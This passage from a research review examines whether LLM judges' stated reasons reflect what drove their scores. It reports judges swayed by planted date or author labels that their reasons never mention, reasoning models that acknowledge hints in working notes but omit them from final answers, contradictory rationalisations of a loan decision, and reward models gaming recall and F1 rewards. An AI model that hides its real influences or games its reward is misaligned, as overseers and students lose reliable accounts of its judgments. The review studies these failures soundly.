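SHAP looks better when the changes are compared with how much each scorer's scores normally vary. Deleting ten sentences changed the fine-tuned scorers' scores by between 0.24 and 1.08 standard deviations of their own scores, and the LLMs' by between 0.04 and 0.34. But even this comparison doesn't separate the quality of the explanations from differences between the scorers, because an LLM that weighs a whole lesson may react little to the loss of any ten sentences, however well chosen.

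A fairer comparison holds the scorer constant, as Bueno and colleagues did for six models. Deleting the sentences chosen by the LLMs from a fine-tuned scorer's input moved its score much less than deleting those identified by SHAP. This is unsurprising, because SHAP had been applied to that scorer and the LLMs had not analysed it. The study's best evidence for SHAP comes from the reverse test. Deleting the top sentence that SHAP had identified for a fine-tuned model often caused a jump in an LLM's score, and further deletions changed it little. However, the random control gives only an average over ten deletions, so it can't show whether a random first deletion would also cause a jump.

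The LLMs' task also differed from the one the conclusion suggests. The prompt said that an expert had given the score, when in fact a model had, and asked which sentences had most strongly influenced that score. An LLM that followed this prompt would look for what an expert would notice, not for what had affected its own score. The prompt also invited sentences that counted for or against the teacher, but the reported averages let increases and decreases cancel out. An LLM that correctly picked five sentences of each kind could therefore appear to have picked sentences with no influence.

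Finally, the LLMs returned only sentence numbers, which the paper calls "rationales", and wrote no critiques. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a remark like "the evidence is thin" is faithful. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), which tested explanations that are easier to check, found that their faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task. It found no reason to trust free-form explanations more, since they are harder to test.

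The study supports the narrower conclusion that SHAP found sentences that influenced these fine-tuned scorers, while LLMs asked to act as an expert's interpreter often failed to find sentences that had much effect on their own scores.

### Whether deletion damages the text

A deletion can change a score because it leaves the text incoherent, not because the deleted sentence was important. If someone deletes a teacher's question, "What's ten times 32?", the student's answer no longer makes sense. Bueno and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that it may affect LLMs more, since they learn from coherent text.

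They reply that random deletions also damage the text but have much less effect. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that losing any ten sentences would produce the same change. For ALBERT base and BERT large, random deletions produced a quarter to a third of the change that SHAP's selections did, so some of the effect is probably general damage. DeBERTa V3 large is a poor example of SHAP's success, because random deletions moved its score slightly further than SHAP's selections did, and in the opposite direction.

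The control doesn't rule out that the chosen sentences mattered more to the coherence of the lesson. The researchers matched the random sentences only for length, and a transcript is harder to follow without a question that three students go on to answer than without an aside of the same length. A stricter control would replace questions with other questions, or rewrite the sentence to remove the feedback but keep the conversation intact.

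### Cues that the explanation leaves out

A cue test avoids this damage because the text under evaluation stays the same. The best-known early example is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. They biased the prompts for reasoning problems, for instance by arranging the right answers in the worked examples in a positional pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. As Young summarises the result in *Lie to Me* (2026), these features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

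Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, applied the idea to LLM judges. Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and gave a brief reason for each choice. The researchers added an invented label to each answer or story, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "a long time ago (in 1950)", and then swapped the labels within each pair. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the recent date than when the other did, and never mentioned the dates. Claude 3 Haiku showed a gap of 71 points when judging stories, and it never mentioned the dates either. An earlier, smaller study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), also found that judges' reasons never mentioned the labels.

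The date of a factual answer may be relevant, since a 1950 answer about medicine could well be out of date, but a judge that takes the date into account should say so. The failure to do this is clearer for stories, where the effects were larger on average and the judges mentioned the labels in only 2% of their reasons, compared with 10% for factual answers. All six judges are now old. The prompt also asked only for a brief reason, which may have left little room to list every influence.

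### Five ways to label the same summaries

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, measured changes in the explanations as well as in the verdicts. Five small open-weight judges compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries of a pair as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The researchers showed the judges each pair under five conditions:

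- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** summary 1 carries the label of a language model and summary 2 that of an older program that extracts sentences. (For the paraphrased pairs, the label on summary 2 was in fact false.)
- **Flip:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** credible badges that give no information.
- **Reveal-After:** swapped labels, which the researchers correct after the judge has given a verdict.

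When the prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation, the judges never declared a tie, although they could have. The table shows how often, in 1,000 comparisons, they preferred summary 1.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
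| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but the judges did not always follow them. If the judges had preferred whichever summary carried the language model's label, Flip would have moved them towards summary 2, but they still favoured summary 1. Tapwal and colleagues measure anchoring as the share of movement away from the blind results that goes towards the side the label favours. For this prompt, it is 1.00 under Truth and about 0 under Flip. The Flip value makes the judges look unaffected by swapped labels, even though their verdicts had moved a long way.

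In the Reveal-After condition, the judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. Mistral-7B changed 76%, although it had chosen summary 1 every time under both Truth and Flip. The correction itself seems to have mattered more than the content of the labels. When the two summaries were identical, the judges declared a tie at least 97% of the time despite different labels, so labels may have an effect only where the texts differ in a way that could justify a choice.

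To find out whether explanations changed too, the researchers took the cases in which a judge gave the same verdict under Blind and Flip. They turned both explanations into embeddings and calculated

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

where 0 means the same explanation and 1 the greatest possible difference. They report a drift of 0.75 to 0.81. That is hard to believe, since it implies a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower, and two explanations of one verdict on the same texts would normally be similar. The number may really belong to another of the paper's measures, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount.

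A second measure is whether the explanation's language shifts to suit the label when the verdict stays the same. Its value was about 0.43 for Mistral-7B and between 0.25 and 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, but at most 0.10 for the other three judges. So for some judges, a label changed the stated reasons even where it didn't change the verdict. This is a reason to doubt the explanations but not proof that they are wrong, because a summary can have several merits and two different explanations could both be accurate.

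### Fixing the evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues also tried two prompts meant to make judges more reliable. In one, they asked the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the other, called Proof-Before-Preference, they had the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations but no verdict. The judge could not change these notes afterwards and had to base its scores on them alone.

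Judges given a list of criteria were still influenced by labels. They declared ties in 71% to 84% of cases without labels but in only 8% to 22% in the Truth condition, so the labels led them to find a winner in pairs they had considered equal. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, these judges were also more easily swayed than judges asked for an immediate verdict. The criteria may have given them more ways to describe padding as a merit, such as completeness.

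Fixing the notes first worked much better. Judges revised 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the labels were corrected, compared with 76% to 82% for the criteria prompt. Much of this gain comes from ties, which made up 82% to 94% of verdicts in the blind condition. Ties were usually the right answer here, and the labels had almost no effect on the few pairs that the judges did decide. For Gemma-2-9B under Truth, those pairs split 39 to 36.

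The pairs were nearly equal by design, so it is unknown whether the method makes judges too ready to declare a tie when one summary is better. The judge could also see the labels while writing its notes, so a stronger version would hide them until the notes were complete. Even then, a judge could faithfully base its scores on notes that left out something important.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models have more opportunity to report what influenced them because they write working notes. To test these notes, researchers usually ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and, when the model switches to that answer, check whether its notes mention the hint. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

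Young tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured an answer or an answer supposedly taken from a stolen key. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models acknowledged the stolen key in 79.4% of cases, but a claim about their own earlier answer in only 35.5%.

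These rates depend heavily on the method. A different classifier put the overall rate at 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, and Young suggests that more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment explain part of the difference. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and its hints suggest a wrong answer, so a switch to the hinted answer is unlikely to be a coincidence.

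For students and other readers of critiques, it matters more that models often mention a hint in their working notes but not in their final answers. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the working notes mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) likewise found that, in 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the answer, it appeared only in the notes 55.4% of the time and only in the answer 0.5% of the time. The models were answering questions, not writing critiques, and short answers leave little room to discuss influences. Still, if LLM judges behave the same way, a student who sees only the critique would miss most of what the notes contain.

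The newest commercial models are hard for outsiders to check because many show users only a summary of their written reasoning. Anthropic says the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, reflects the model's later behaviour well, but that is the developer's own assessment.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests look for failures that will disappear as models improve, and ignore what explanations do get right. They ask instead whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour. A model first makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. Another model then predicts the decision on a similar case from the data, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is

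gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had made the same decision. This suggests the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider could not guess.

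But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle that it should not take active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve into the men. As with a surrogate model, good predictions don't prove that an explanation names the real cause.

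Tests of faithfulness can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because every test is a proxy with its own assumptions. A developer who wants to rely on a judge's critiques would benefit from running more than one test on the kind of work the judge will mark.

### One set of facts, two explanations

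Real applications contain cues that experimenters would not think to plant. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a language model suggest possible influences on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, then tested each by adding it to applications and removing it. They looked for factors that changed a model's decisions but that the model cited in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

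In one loan application, the researchers added a sentence about the applicant's minority religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision from rejection to approval. It did not mention religion in either explanation. When it rejected the application, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio too great a problem, and when it approved the application, it said that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the effect was small, at 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions.

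Each of the two explanations cites a real figure and a relevant norm and would convince most readers, so readers can see the problem only by comparing them. An LLM judge could do the same with the uniforms essay, calling its single school "thin evidence" when the essay carries one author's name and "a telling example" when it carries another's.

### Faithful accounts of bad reasons

Two of the judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested mentioned the labels relatively often in their reasons. On factual questions, the supposed author's education appeared in 76% of Qwen3-235B's reasons and 58% of Gemma-3-27B's. The dates appeared in 57% and 46%, and still shifted the judges' choices by 32 and 37 percentage points. Mentioning a label does not prove that it had an effect, since both judges also often mentioned the author's ethnicity, which had no consistent influence on their choices. But if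 a judge prefers an answer because an educated person supposedly wrote it, and its explanation gives that reason, the explanation is faithful. The author's education is still a poor reason, because the judge can compare the text of the two answers.

A reader who sees such a reason can reject the verdict, but only by applying a standard from outside the experiment. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions, and leave open whether a given effect is inappropriate. For example, they found that QwQ-32B favoured job applicants with better Spanish. Better Spanish could be a good reason to interview someone for a job with Spanish-speaking customers and a bad one for many other jobs, but the effect would be the same size in both cases.

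Suppose the judge writes that the uniforms essay lost a point because it does not have five paragraphs, and repeated experiments confirm this. The student knows what produced the 3 and could get a 4 by adding a paragraph break, but still has no reason to believe that a good argument needs five paragraphs.

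## Comparing an evaluator's reasons with experts' reasons

Two markers can give an essay the same score for different reasons. Suppose a teacher gives the uniforms essay a 3 because its only evidence is one school's results, and an LLM judge gives it a 3 because it does not have five paragraphs. Comparing only their scores would show perfect agreement.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose the better of two AI answers to questions in their fields. An LLM judge made the same choice 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% of the time in mental health, where guessing would give about 50%. Newer judges may well do better, but even one that agreed with dietitians 95% of the time could have reasons that no dietitian would accept, so agreement on reasons has to be measured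 separately.

### Rationale consistency

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, introduced such a measure and called it rationale consistency. They started from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two AI answers and explain their preferences, and took 1,000 comparisons from it. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the experts' comments into separate points, each about a specific fault. It drops vague remarks and merges duplicates. The researchers kept only comparisons with three to seven points.
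2. The judge under test lists five reasons for its verdict. Another language model compares these with the experts' points and scores each match from 0 (the point is missing, contradicted or only vaguely stated) to 1 (the same point with the same key evidence). Each reason can match only one point, and each point only one reason.
3. A program finds the set of matches with the highest total and divides this total by the number of expert points. The result is the judge's recall, the share of the experts' points that it recovered.

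Rationale consistency is the average recall over all the comparisons.

The same calculation works for a single essay. Suppose a teacher makes four points about the uniforms essay: it relies on one school, it ignores other explanations for the rise in results, its conclusion repeats its introduction, and it confuses "their" with "there". A judge writes that "one school proves little, since a new head teacher could explain the rise", and that "there are some spelling errors". The first remark covers two of the teacher's points but can match only one, so it scores 1. The second matches the last point only weakly and might score 0.25. Recall is 1.25 / 4, or about 0.31. The one-to-one rule prevents a judge from getting credit for several points with one broad remark, but here it also means the judge gets no credit for a point it did make.

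### The advertisement example

In one HelpSteer3 comparison, a user asked for advertisements for "Tips", with the message that people should play their game in advance to relieve stress. The request included the words "count limit 100". The experts preferred answer B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3.

| Experts' point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the product's name | missed | found |
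| A uses hashtags, which do not suit advertisements | missed | missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | missed | found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | found |
| Recall | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

O3-mini preferred B because B used emoji, labelled each option clearly and had a heading that described the ads as "Under 100 Characters". It gave B credit for the heading without checking the length of either answer's ads. O3 checked the lengths and also identified a fault in the answer it preferred.

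### Results for 19 models

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models, most of them now superseded, and even the best had a rationale consistency of about 0.4. Models with similar accuracy often differed widely in how well their reasons matched the experts'. O3-mini chose the experts' preferred answer about as often as o3 did, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash likewise had similar accuracy to Gemini 3 Pro but lower rationale consistency.

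The measurements seem fairly stable. When the researchers used a different language model for the matching, the results barely changed (R² = 0.983). The models also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing comparisons that other people had annotated (rank correlation of 0.85).

The researchers call a right verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term is confusing here because it usually refers to a model that conceals its goals, and the researchers did not test for deception or faithfulness.

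A value of 0.4 is hard to judge without knowing how many of one expert's points another expert would recover. Each list also pools comments from three people, so it probably contains more than any one of them would have written. When a list has seven points, five reasons can cover at most 71% of it. The lists also include only faults, so a judge gets no credit for correctly explaining what is good about the better answer. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing judges on the same lists than for deciding whether any of them reasons well.

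### Training a judge on reasons

Developers usually train generative reward models, which write an assessment before their verdict, by rewarding correct verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared this with a reward that also depends on reasons:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × average precision

Average precision is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. For each matching reason, a program calculates the share of reasons up to and including that one that match. It then adds these shares and divides the sum by the number of points the experts made. If the experts made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the fourth and fifth match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16.

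Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse:

| Rationale consistency on | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The model trained on verdicts alone learned to praise the winner without comparing it with the loser. The share of these one-sided reasons, as labelled by another language model, rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, it fell to almost zero. The combined reward also improved verdicts. On two other tests, the larger of the two trained models averaged 84.6% with the combined reward, compared with 80.3% after training on verdicts alone.

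The gain on HelpSteer3 may partly reflect that dataset's style of criticism, since rationale consistency on creative writing ended only slightly higher than it started. The training prompt also asked the model to predict which answer experts would favour, so the model may have learned to anticipate experts' reasons rather than report its own. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model's verdicts were inconsistent with the reasons it had just listed.

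### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

A judge that has to pick one of two answers will be right about half the time by guessing. In mathematics, by contrast, an invalid argument rarely leads to the right answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, use this difference to explain why correct verdicts are weak evidence of good judging. They compared judges' critiques with the human critiques in HelpSteer3 and found that many correct verdicts came with flawed critiques:

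| Judge | Share of correct verdicts with a flawed critique |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.6% |
| RM-R1, a small open reward model | 44.2% |

The paper illustrates the problem with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge picked the right one but wrote that both were factually correct and that the winner was better structured. The human had picked it because the other answer contained historical errors.

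A critique counts as "flawed" here if it has too little in common with the human one, so a sound critique that makes different points would count as flawed. To check this method, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each critique's main points with those of the human critique, its verdicts matched 45 of the 49 labels. Without the human critiques, they matched only 36. Including the human critiques helped, but 49 cases are too few to show how often the method penalises a good critique.

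The researchers also discovered that recall is risky as a training reward. Their model learned to list a great many criticisms, since any of them might match. They switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's own criticisms that match:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that lists 20 criticisms and recovers all four expert points has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, which gives an F1 of 0.33. A judge that lists five criticisms and recovers three of the four points has an F1 of 0.67. After longer training, the model began to exploit F1 too by repeating the same criticism, and the researchers had to instruct the comparing model to look for repetition.

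A small model trained with the improved reward averaged 63.4% on seven tests of its verdicts, compared with 61.6% without the human critiques. (The paper reports 64.8%, but the seven results it lists average 63.4%.) This fits the finding that training on reasons improves verdicts, but the two papers are not independent. Both come from teams at Alibaba and take their human reasons from HelpSteer3.

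### Lawyers and human rights cases

In professional fields, researchers can ask experts whether an evaluator's reasons are good enough. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) did this in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* for a text model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in a case. They used two techniques, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages that supposedly explain each prediction. MaRC hides as much of the text as it can without changing the prediction. ISR tries several ways of scoring the words and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

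One lawyer, Expert A, read the facts of ten cases in which the Court had found a violation and marked the passages that supported that outcome. Another lawyer, Expert B, then saw only the passages selected by Expert A and by each of the two techniques. For each set, Expert B judged whether the passages supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that there had been one. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven.

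MaRC had done well on automatic tests of faithfulness. On a measure of how much the model's confidence falls without the chosen passages, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.45 for random passages. Passages can therefore affect a model's prediction without giving a lawyer grounds for it.

Many of the extracted passages were barely readable. One that ISR selected from a dispute over a Moscow flat reads "the city . 6 . on an". Expert A mostly chose whole paragraphs, which preserved the order of events. The legal model may have relied on poor cues, or on sensible ones that the techniques cut off mid-sentence. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by extending every fragment to a full sentence before Expert B saw it.

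The comparison also favoured Expert A, who knew the outcome in advance and whose passages were easy to recognise as a person's work. Only one lawyer judged the passages, for ten cases. None of the passages stated a legal norm, so the study does not show how lawyers would rate a written critique. The researchers tried replacing Expert B with three open-weight language models, but the models' agreement with Expert B was between −0.23 and 0.40 (Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement).

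### Counsellors and four recent models

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) compared written reasons for scores in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 each scored 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, in which AI models played both the counsellor and the client. Fifteen counselling experts rated the same sessions without knowing how the researchers had produced each one. The criteria came from motivational interviewing, a method in which the counsellor helps clients find their own reasons to change.

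All four models rated overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.17 to 1.93 points on a five-point scale. Their reasons help explain the gap. The experts criticised counsellors for being too directive, reflecting clients' emotions only superficially and missing chances to explore their motives for change. The models often rewarded a respectful tone, a coherent structure and quick progress towards a plan. Quick progress can be a fault in motivational interviewing, because a counsellor who plans too early may be giving advice before the client is ready for it.

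Claude Opus 4.8 most consistently raised the same concerns as the experts, and its scores were also the closest to theirs, with an average difference of 0.60 points across all the criteria. The other models' average differences were between 0.76 and 1.21 points. How closely a model repeated its own scores was a poor guide to how closely it agreed with the experts. On empathy, for example, every model gave much the same scores when it repeated the task, but GPT-5.5 scored the sessions about a point higher on average than the experts did.

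The comparison of reasons was qualitative, so it doesn't show how many of the experts' points each model recovered. The experts also disagreed a good deal. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26 on most criteria, where 1 is perfect, and 0.03 on how well the counsellor softened clients' arguments against changing. The simulated clients hardly resisted change, so there was little of this skill to observe. Averaging many experts' ratings gives a more reliable score, but there is no obvious way to average their reasons.

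### Whether experts can report their reasons

These comparisons all use experts' stated reasons as the standard, although those reasons may not be what led the experts to their verdicts. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice usually give a plausible cause rather than one they have observed in themselves. An LLM judge's explanation is similar when it leaves out the date on an answer even though the date changed the verdict.

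This conclusion is controversial. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts it with the view of Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a valuable source of data when combined with other sources. How reliable a report is may depend largely on when people give it. A marker who thinks aloud while reading an essay has less opportunity to invent a justification than one who explains the score a week later.

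Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, asked what the scoring criteria mean to the raters who apply them. In a think-aloud study, *The process of the assessment of writing performance*, Lumley had four experienced raters describe their thinking as they scored 24 texts by adult learners of English. The raters struggled to reconcile the wording of the rating scale with their complex first impression of the text. If a rater settles on a 3 from the first impression and then looks for descriptions in the scale that fit, the written reasons will follow the scale even though the impression determined the score.

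Experts may also use criteria they could not have listed beforehand. The education researcher Royce Sadler argued in 2009 that assessors who work from a fixed list of criteria often come across a quality that matters but isn't on it. For example, a teacher may never have thought to write "does not contradict its own example" in a rubric, but would notice if an essay contradicted its own example.

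Experts often disagree too, like the committees that chose weights for e-rater. Erdosy (2001) notes that raters judge essays differently even when they work from the same descriptions of each level. An LLM judge that matched one rater's reasons perfectly might therefore match another's poorly.

### An audit of tutors' explanations

Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, looked for signs that human markers justify their scores after the fact. Ten tutors produced 400 assessments of 100 stories by secondary-school students. They scored each story on ten criteria, such as plot and accuracy, wrote comments and highlighted passages as evidence. The researchers then calculated how much of each total score they could reconstruct from these explanations. Removing an important criterion changed the reconstructed score substantially (by 34% on average for description),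 while removing highlighted passages changed it very little. The researchers suggest that the tutors may have highlighted passages mainly to justify scores they had already settled on.

The formula largely guarantees this result. For each criterion, it assigns every highlighted passage the fraction of the available marks that the tutor gave, then averages over the passages. If a tutor gives 2 marks out of 3 for characters and highlights four passages, each passage gets 2/3, so the average is 2/3. The average stays the same as long as at least one passage is left, and falls to zero only when none are. Deleting one of several passages therefore could not change it, however much the tutor had relied on that passage. The researchers say that their tests do not identify what caused the scores.

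A simpler analysis in the same paper avoids this problem. The number of passages that a tutor highlighted for each criterion explained only 16% of the variation in total scores. The passages may still have mattered, because tutors can highlight a passage for praise or for criticism, and one very bad sentence may affect a score more than five small slips.

The audit shows that tutors record different kinds of reasons. One group highlighted an average of 1.68 passages per story for accuracy, while the other group highlighted 0.68. A judge that pointed out every grammatical error would match the first group's records better, even if both groups had noticed the same errors.

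### Guidance from what tutors do

If experts cannot fully explain their skill, a language model might infer some of it from their work. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk et al., 2026) tested this on replies to children's mistakes in mathematics. In an earlier study, researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o to extract the experts' thinking from 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's.

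They then had 456 people who had never tutored mathematics write replies to pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o rated these replies, along with experts' replies to the same mistakes, from 0 to 10 for usefulness and care.

| Guidance for the novices | Experts' average lead, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three-step guide from the interviews | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
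| GPT-4o's guide, written from the conversations | −0.09 |

The guide based on the conversations beat the interview guide by about half a point. When GPT-4o had not seen the conversations, its guide was no better than the interview guide, so the experts' replies evidently contained something useful that the interview guide lacked. Cho and colleagues see this as support for the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell".

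The title claims more than the evidence supports. The guide from the conversations had a clear advantage over the interview guide for care, but not for usefulness. It also had separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and for encouragement, while the interview guide included encouragement and motivation only as options in long lists. When the researchers limited GPT-4o's guide to three steps, its advantage over the interview guide disappeared. The experts may therefore have known and said that encouragement matters, and the format of the interview guide may have made it easy to overlook.

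A guide can also help novices without describing how experts think. In another part of the study, GPT-4o used its guide to write replies, then rated them higher than the experts' replies. The guide may have captured what GPT-4o rates highly in addition to what experts do. And replying to a child's mistake is a different task from marking, so the study is only indirect evidence that teachers' stated reasons for a score are incomplete.

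### What a low match can mean

Suppose a teacher's list of faults in the uniforms essay mentions the single school, the repetitive conclusion and the spelling. An LLM judge gives a reason that isn't on the list. There are at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Example of the judge's reason |
|---|---|
| The reason is wrong | "The essay should report a significance test." |
| The reason is valid, but the teacher did not think of it | "The second paragraph mentions that the exam became easier that year, which could explain the rise." |
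| The teacher's record is incomplete | "The essay moves from 'results rose' to 'uniforms work' without an argument." The teacher noticed this too but did not write it down. |

The measures covered so far treat all three alike, since recall gives no credit for any of them and precision counts each one against the judge. Valid but unmatched reasons may be common, as they were in *Tree-of-Concerns*. The instructors who marked the computer science answers rarely suggested improvements to the weakest students, but that doesn't make a model's suggestions wrong.

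Preparing the experts' lists can also remove valid reasons. In rationale consistency, GPT-5 drops remarks that it classifies as vague and points on which the experts contradict each other. If one expert thinks an answer is too long and another thinks it is too short, it discards both points, and a judge gets no credit for agreeing with either.

A point the experts did record may also be open to question. In the advertisement example, the request includes "count limit 100" without specifying characters or words. Every ad in answer A was well under 100 words, but three of the four exceeded 100 characters, though only because of their hashtags. O3-mini didn't mention any of this, so its reasons were still poor. But a judge that had pointed out the ambiguity would have lost credit for a good observation.

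### A design that tells them apart

Blind ratings by other experts could separate these explanations. Cho and colleagues used blind ratings to check GPT-4o's scores. Eight experienced tutors rated replies from experts, novices and GPT-4o without knowing which was which. The same could be done with reasons, for example in the following way:

1. Several teachers mark the same essays independently. They think aloud as they read, and then write down their reasons for each score.
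2. The LLM judge marks the essays and lists its own reasons.
3. An editor splits both sets into single points and rewrites them in a uniform style, so that fluency and length do not reveal their source. The editor also adds some false points, such as criticisms that belong to a different essay.
4. Other teachers read each essay and rate every point without knowing who made it or what score the essay received. They say whether it is true of the essay, whether the norm behind it applies to this assignment, and how much it matters.
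5. The researchers look for the judge's unmatched points in the recordings of the first teachers thinking aloud.

The false points show whether the raters will accept anything that sounds reasonable. Comparing the first teachers' lists with each other gives one expert's recall against another's list, which is missing from the 19-model study.

Suppose the researchers run this on 100 essays, with four points from a teacher and five from the judge for each. The judge's reasons match 160 of the teacher's 400 points, so recall is 0.40. That leaves 340 of the judge's 500 points unmatched. The blind raters reject 140 of these as wrong or irrelevant and accept the other 200. Perhaps 60 of the accepted points appear in the recordings, so the teacher noticed them but did not write them down. The remaining 140 are valid reasons that the teacher seems to have missed. If the raters had instead rejected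 320 of the 340, recall would still have been 0.40, but the judge would have been much worse.

The raters would also assess the 240 points that only the teacher made. If they accepted 200 of them, the judge would have missed 200 real faults, even if its own unmatched reasons were good.

Recordings are better evidence than asking the teachers afterwards whether they noticed a fault, because people can easily come to believe that they did. The recordings are still incomplete, since nobody says everything they think. The ratings show only whether a reason is good, so finding out whether it produced the judge's score would require changing the essay or its labels.

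Raters who agree on the facts may still disagree about a norm. Half might accept the reason that one school's results are too little evidence, while the other half think one example is enough for a persuasive essay by a fourteen-year-old. Averaging their ratings would make the reason look mediocre. It would be better to report the split and ask both groups what they think the assignment was for.

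## Whether acting on an explanation changes the outcome

A student who gets a low score usually wants to know what to do about it, so one way to test an explanation is to change what it cites and see whether the score changes and whether the essay gets better. Three revisions of the uniforms essay, each kept at 550 words, show that one can happen without the other.

| Revision | Linear scorer's mark | Quality of the essay |
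|---|---|---|
| Insert ten phrases such as "according to many people" | Rises from 3.0 to 4.0 | No better |
| Replace a repetitive sentence with one about a neighbouring school without uniforms, where results stayed flat | Stays at 3.0 | Better, because the results were not rising everywhere |
| Correct half the errors | Rises from 3.0 to 3.4 | Slightly better |

A student who acted on the LLM judge's remark about thin evidence by adding the neighbouring school would improve the essay but not raise its score from the linear scorer.

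The linear scorer's table of contributions may not help either if the student needs a particular mark. Suppose a college requires a 4. The uniforms essay loses 0.6 for evidence phrases and 0.2 for errors, and bringing both features up to the average raises the score only to 3.8. The table lists every deduction correctly, but the student has to do better than average on a feature other than length to reach a 4.

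### Two separate bars to public housing

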